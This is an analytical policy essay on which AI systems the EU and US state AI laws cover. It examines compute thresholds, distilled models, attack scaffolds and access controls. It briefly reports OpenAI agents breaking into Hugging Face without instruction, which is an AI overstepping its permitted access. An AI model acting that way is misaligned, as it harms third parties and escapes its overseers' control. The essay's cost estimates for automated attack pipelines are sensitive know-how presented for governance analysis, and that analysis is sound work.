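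The Code can't require developers to test models with scaffolds that don't exist yet. It partly makes up for this by calling for updated assessments when changes such as new tools or more inference compute undermine the original ones. But the Code applies in full only to systemic-risk models, so a small open model could become dangerous in a popular scaffold without anyone having to run the Code's tests on it.

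Developers that must test their models still have a lot of freedom in how they report the results, and could make a model look much safer by reporting its average score instead of its worst. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, rewording each request in several ways and placing it in a simulated workplace. When they scored each item by the model's worst response instead of its average, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Some drop was inevitable, since the lowest of several scores can't be above their average, and these tests mostly measure whether a model behaves safely rather than what it can do.

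### Deciding which models to test

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all these criticisms and still ask how a regulator should choose which models to test. Thorough elicitation takes skilled people, secure computers and weeks of work. CAISSI could do it for only a few models a year, so regulators need a less demanding way to select them. The executive order relies on developers to volunteer their models, while the EU relies mostly on compute.

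The most direct alternative to a training-compute threshold is a cheap capability test. The July study of Cybench used 39 challenges with three runs per challenge, and usually capped spending at $2.10 per run.

39 × 3 × $2.10 ≈ $246

At that price, a regulator could screen 1,000 models for about $250,000 in model charges. This weakens the 2024 objection that only the largest companies could afford to test models that nobody suspects of being dangerous. Screening all 80,000 altered versions of Llama that one website listed would cost almost $20 million, twice CAISSI's annual budget, but nobody needs to test every minor variation.

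The screen would have to count refusals as possible successes, or it would classify Fable 5 as harmless. It would also need new questions regularly and a cutoff score low enough to catch models that might improve in a better scaffold, though a lower cutoff sends more harmless models on to the expensive tests. No one has measured how well such a screen predicts success in complete attacks, and a regulator would need to know that before relying on it.

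Other signals could help select models for screening. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that a distilled model could qualify because its teacher did. However, it can be hard to establish where a model's training data came from, as the unproven suspicions about GLM-5.2 show. Specialised security training is another useful sign, but it would flag IBM's CyberPal models, which are for defenders, as well as alias3-micro, the small model that Alias Robotics trained on security tasks. User numbers, which Annex XIII already includes, help in estimating how far a failure might spread but are little help in judging what one attacker could do in private.

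A regulator could also watch for evidence from outside the developer, such as published benchmark results or a new scaffold that makes an older model much better. These signals are easy to collect and would cover models trained with well below 10^25 operations. But most of them appear only after release, when an open-weight model is already on other people's computers. Training compute is known earlier, so the Code of Practice also gives it a smaller role in scheduling tests. Developers choose points during training at which to run quick automated tests, and they can set a point by the amount of compute used. The response to the model then depends on the test results.

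## Which systems the laws of 2025 and 2026 reach

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each adopted a law on advanced AI. All three use nearly the same rule to determine which models and companies they cover, based on 10^26 operations of training compute. The European Union kept its lower threshold of 10^25 and explained when a company that modifies another company's model takes on duties of its own. A scaffold adds nothing to training compute, so it can't move a model across any of these thresholds.

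### One definition in three states

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data and be adaptable to many different tasks, which probably excludes specialised biological tools, however much compute they use. Operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the threshold, so reasoning training does too.

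Any company that has trained or started training a frontier model must publish basic information about each one it releases and report critical safety incidents. Only "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments with each new frontier model.

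The framework SB 53 requires has to include capability thresholds, so the law uses compute as a first filter and tested capability as a second, much as Heim and Koessler proposed. But each developer chooses its own thresholds, and the law sets no standard for how demanding they should be.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which a criminal supervised an agent and approved its main steps might fall outside that part of the definition. The law also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software, unless the model contributed materially. A developer therefore has to consider what its model could do in someone else's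 scaffold, but only if the model is a frontier model.

In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. For now, the law encourages developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Compute meets these criteria well, for the reasons Heim and Koessler gave in 2024, while capability tests give developers little advance notice. The review could easily change the compute threshold,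 but its criteria make a switch to tested capability unlikely.

New York's RAISE Act started out broader. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. It classed developers as large once they had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it only after the legislature agreed to amend it.

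Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no distillation clause. The amendments replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The distillation clause might have covered few models anyway. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.1 × 10^21 operations, including generating the training text. On H100 chips at 40% utilization and $1.80 an hour, the price Heim and Koessler used, that would cost about $1,400. A distillation of that size would have been exempt unless the cost of the smaller model's earlier training also counted toward the $5 million.

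New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have duties under the law, but only large frontier developers face its civil penalties for breaking the publication and reporting rules.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same 10^26 and $500 million figures. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework begins a year later.

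Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and assesses its internal controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat any capability tests, so a developer could still pass by following an undemanding framework.

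*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes New York's law as requiring more than $100 million in compute costs and using a 100-person threshold for catastrophic risk. The final text contains neither and uses California's definitions instead.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model others have trained becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Freshfields, a change is presumed significant when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that compute, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and one-third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

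The one-third rule applies only to outside developers. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when the original provider trains its own model further, the result counts as the same model, however much compute the extra training takes. An outside developer that passes the one-third threshold usually has to document only its modification. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the outside developer takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

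The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The one-third threshold is more than twice the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos recommended for the United States. Under their scaling law, training a model with a third more compute would reduce its loss by about 4%.

(4/3)^−0.15 ≈ 0.958

Reasoning training can improve a model far more than that while using less compute. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training, so a company that gave someone else's model the same training would have stayed under the one-third threshold.

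Specialised security training is even further below the limit than distillation. The main phase of training for alias3-micro took about 2.6 × 10^19 operations, less than a thousandth of the lowest limit in the guidelines, which is one-third of 10^23. The distillation of R1 into the 32-billion-parameter model used about a thirtieth of that limit.

A company that builds a scaffold uses no training compute, so it can't become a provider this way. According to PPC Land, when one company builds another's model into its system, the model's provider normally keeps the model duties. The company that builds the system takes on the Act's duties for AI systems, which depend largely on the system's purpose. A recruitment tool could therefore face stricter rules than a general coding agent that is much better at attacking networks.

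The American laws have no equivalent of the one-third rule. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of training compute. Most naturally read, this means a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer only if its own training passes that threshold. This is somewhat uncertain because the law also counts the original training run toward the model's total.

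### The review of the EU threshold

By July 2025, several governments and experts thought the EU threshold was outdated. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported revising it and letting developers rebut the classification. The Commission can itself change the figure through a delegated act, which amends technical parts of a law, and it planned to brief the member states in September.

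In October, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six external studies. Their subjects include compute thresholds, safety benchmarks, changes in a model's behaviour and ways to identify high-impact capabilities, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). In the study on compute thresholds, Erben and colleagues proposed adjusting the threshold through regular reviews, with ongoing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

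According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, another of the studies proposed classifying models partly by reach, meaning how many people use them. Annex XIII already includes the number of users among its criteria.

In November, CERRE questioned whether training compute was a sufficient, or even a necessary, sign of risk. The April 2026 evidence on small models gives reason to doubt that high training compute is necessary for finding software flaws, but not that it is necessary for complete attacks. If compute isn't necessary for some dangerous ability, raising the threshold can't help regulators find the models that have it.

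Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of 9 April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to a change. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 on 27 July. The Commission may have acted between then and December, but these records contain no such decision, so the comparison of rules below uses 10^25.

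### How many models the thresholds cover

In April 2025, Epoch AI's data showed about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two with more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts both counts using an Epoch AI database of notable models.

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
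| 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They first projected the total compute that the industry would use for AI. Data on past training suggested growth by a factor of 6.3 a year, while a more detailed analysis of chip production and spending suggested 3.4. They gave the second figure three times as much weight.

0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

Kumar and Manning then assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. To divide the training compute among models of different sizes, they used the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of all training compute.

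That pattern predates reasoning training, and the forecast predates GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If other developers made the same choice, fewer models than expected would pass 10^26. But Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, so the true count could be higher. The number of models a law covers will differ from that count, because some developers won't offer their models in Europe or the United States.

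Another reason Kumar and Manning thought their count might be too low was that the EU might also regulate companies that add scaffolding to a model. The Commission's guidelines, published three months later, made this unlikely because the one-third rule counts only training compute.

SB 53 may not have covered most of the leading models from the year California enacted it. Epoch AI estimates that most of them were trained with fewer than 6 × 10^25 operations. If those estimates are right, a company could have released one of the best models in the world without SB 53 requiring a transparency report on it. The company might still have been a frontier developer because of some larger model, but the law requires the reports and the framework only for frontier models.

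A relative threshold would keep the number of models steadier. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would include a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The number hardly changes because it depends on how developers divide their compute among models, not on how much they use in total. It falls within the range of 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues thought regulators should look for.

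But a relative threshold rises as developers train larger models. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, five times the current EU figure. A model dangerous enough to examine one year could fall below the threshold the next, even if its abilities hadn't changed.

### Four systems under each rule

Four hypothetical cases illustrate how the rules differ. In the first, a company with $10 billion in revenue trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells it in the EU and all three states. In the second, an attacker downloads an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations and runs many copies of it in a scaffold that looks for flaws and tries to exploit them. In the third, a developer distils a frontier model into a small one whose own training takes fewer than 10^25 operations. In the fourth, a software firm trains no models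 but sells a scaffold that its customers connect to other companies' models.

| Rule | Frontier model from a large developer | Open model in an attack pipeline | Distilled model | Scaffold-only firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute presumption (10^25) | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU designation under Annex XIII | Not needed | Possible, but the duties fall on the model's provider | Possible | No |
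| EU one-third rule for modifiers | No, because the company trained the model itself | Only after heavy retraining | Only if distillation takes more than a third of the student's earlier compute | No |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 (10^26) | Yes, with the full duties | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, if the NSA finds the capability and the developer takes part | Unlikely, because the process is for models still in development | Possible, if the developer takes part | Probably not, because the order classifies models |

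None of the laws that use compute thresholds covers the attack pipeline. Designation is the only binding way to regulate the model inside it, and the duties would then fall on the model's provider, which may have had no contact with the attacker. The provider could help defenders by testing the model and warning people about it, but it couldn't change the copy on the attacker's computer.

Regulators' knowledge of a distilled model depends on who makes it. If the frontier model's developer makes it, a state regulator already knows the company and can read its framework. But SB 53 doesn't require that framework to cover models below the frontier, so the company could leave the distilled one out. An outside company that trained a distilled model on the frontier model's answers to ordinary requests might be unknown to every regulator.

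The scaffold firm has no duties under any of these rules, even if its product turns an average model into a capable attacker. SB 53 requires the developer of a frontier model to consider harm that the model materially contributes to, including through other software. But if the firm's customers use an open model trained with less than 10^26 operations, no one is required to consider the harm.

Only rules that take capability into account have much chance of reaching the pipeline's model or the distilled one. Designation depends on someone noticing the model, and the executive order depends on a developer volunteering it. Several changes could make the rules less dependent on either, though they differ in what they would catch and who would bear the burden.

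### Lowering the threshold

A threshold of 10^24 would cover the model in the attack pipeline and, by Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek-R1. It would probably miss GPT-OSS-20b, which found the 26-year-old FreeBSD bug when run in AISLE's scanner. With 3.6 billion active parameters, GPT-OSS-20b would need about 46 trillion training tokens to reach 10^24, but only 4.6 trillion to reach 10^23. A regulator who wanted to be fairly sure of covering such models would therefore have to set the threshold at about 10^23.

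According to The Stack, when the Commission issued its guidelines, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 operations and another 126 that might have been. The number of models above 10^23 was roughly 7 to 11 times the number above 10^25. Applying the systemic-risk duties to all of them would burden the developers of many harmless models, and regulators would struggle to read all the reports.

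The cost would be much lower if passing the threshold led only to notification and a cheap capability test. At the $246 per model that the Cybench study implied, testing all 327 models would cost about $80,000, though the number of models to test would grow every year. Triggering such tests seems to be the best use of a lower threshold, but it depends on finding a test that predicts success in real attacks.

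The approach does little to address scaffolding. It would add models to the list but wouldn't show what they could do in a system that nobody had built yet.

### Counting inference

Laws could instead count the compute a model uses when it runs. This would address the gap Ord identified, in which a user makes up for limited training with much more inference. But even a serious attack needs very little compute compared with training.

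AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt at a complete attack on its simulated company network. With a model that has 37 billion active parameters, like R1, the calculation is:

2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 7.4 × 10^18 operations

One H100 chip at 40% utilization would take a little over five hours to run one such attempt. Chips often run much less efficiently when generating text, but even at a tenth of that utilization, the attempt would take only about two days. A thousand agents each making one attempt would use 7.4 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the EU's training threshold.

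An inference threshold low enough to catch one such attack would therefore cover anyone who used a single chip for a few days. Puri found the same problem with fraud and propaganda. Cloud companies could report customers with unusual usage, but they would have to identify it by something other than the number of operations. An attacker with their own chips wouldn't appear in those reports.

Inference compute is more useful for setting test conditions than for deciding which models a law covers. A law could require developers to test models with at least as many tokens as a realistic attacker could afford, and to publish the results at several budgets. The EU Code of Practice already moves toward such a requirement, while the state laws let each developer decide in its own framework. Longer tests would cost the developers of covered models more, but wouldn't extend the law to any new models.

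### Regulating companies

A company-based rule would apply to a developer because of its size or spending and cover everything it builds. The three state laws first use the compute threshold to identify frontier developers, then use revenue only to decide which of them get the heavier duties.

If the company test came first, a large laboratory would have to assess a leading model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, a distilled version of it and an always-on agent built around either. It could no longer keep a dangerous system out of its framework by using less training compute. It would also have to assess models it used only internally, whatever their size. Few companies spend enough to meet the test, so the burden on everyone else would be low.

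Revenue is a poor choice for this test. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, which a start-up could raise from investors long before it had $500 million in sales. A company may also earn little from a model whose parameters it gives away, so a revenue test is most likely to miss independent developers of open models. Counting affiliates' revenue solves this only when the developer belongs to a large group, as Alibaba's Qwen team does.

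Spending on AI research and training would be a better measure. New York's original test, a cumulative $100 million, came closer to this but counted only compute for frontier models. A broader test would cover a laboratory that spread its budget over many smaller runs. Regulators would need to see company accounts and decide how to count chips that a company owns rather than rents.

Even a good spending test would miss cheap systems. Training alias3-micro cost a few hundred dollars, and Wei and colleagues greatly improved an existing agent for less than $36. Company-based rules suit the large developers that first create new abilities, but do much less about people who copy or adapt those abilities.

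### Duties for scaffold builders

Regulating the people who build scaffolds is the most direct way to cover them, but a rule for every scaffold would be unworkable, because a homework helper and an attack agent can use the same loop of model calls and tools. It would also apply to a huge number of small firms and volunteers with no reason to think they were building anything dangerous.

A narrower rule could cover companies that sell systems for finding and exploiting flaws automatically. It could require them to verify their customers, keep records of what the system attacked, and confirm that a customer had permission to test a network. This would cover the scaffold-only firm in the table, whichever model its customers used. The burden would fall mostly on security companies, most of whose customers are defenders.

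Such a rule would do little about free scaffolds. AISLE published its scanner's code, and Vidoc reproduced some of Mythos's findings with an open-source coding agent. An attacker could adapt either one, or pay for a model to write a new one.

The law could also require scaffold builders to tell the model's provider and the regulator when their own tests show that a system can complete attacks its model failed in earlier tests. This would add little work, because the builders would already have run the tests. The reports would give the Commission the evidence it needs to designate a model trained with less than 10^25 operations, and providers would learn when their earlier assessments had become outdated.

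### Controlling access

When customers use a closed model through the developer's servers, the developer can see their requests and refuse them. It can also limit advanced cyber functions to people whose identity and purpose it has checked, as OpenAI did with Astra. These controls depend on the user rather than the model's training compute, and they still work when the customer built the scaffold.

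Access controls can have a large effect. In the July study of Cybench, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by almost 78 percentage points once OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, a larger gain than any scaffold produced in the multi-step tests. Access controls can also make distillation harder if a developer limits customers who collect answers in bulk.

Requiring approval for access also burdens defenders. A small company that needs to test its own software may wait for approval or never get it, while large partners have access from the first day. A law could set a deadline for decisions and let security researchers appeal. Developers would also have to keep more information about their customers, and an attacker might still gain access with a stolen or false identity.

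Access control stops working once anyone can download a model's parameters. A developer can withhold the next version, and a hosting platform can remove the files, but neither affects copies people already have. Restricting chip rentals wouldn't help much either, since the same attack calculation fits on a single chip.

### Open models that are already public

Criminal law applies to anyone who breaks into a computer system, regardless of which model they used or how its developer trained it. It covers the attacker in the table without requiring a regulator to classify the model first, and it puts no burden on people who use the same model lawfully. Lawmakers could extend it to people who knowingly supply an attack scaffold to criminals, which would cover some free scaffolds that rules for commercial sellers miss.

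The main weakness of criminal law is that it usually takes effect after an attack. Police have to identify the attacker, who may be in a country that won't cooperate, and prison sentences do little to deter an intelligence service. Criminal law also works badly when nobody intended the attack. No one at OpenAI had told its agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, so an offence that requires intent would be hard to apply there. Duties to isolate and monitor agents are more useful for such accidents.

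Rules for commercial scaffold builders also cover models whose parameters have been released, because the rules apply to the product whatever model it uses. A lower threshold or a designation can cover the original provider and lead to a belated test of the model. The provider's findings would help defenders decide which software to repair first, but wouldn't restrict anyone who already had the parameters. Counting inference compute covers released models only when a cloud company runs them, and controls on a developer's own servers don't cover them.
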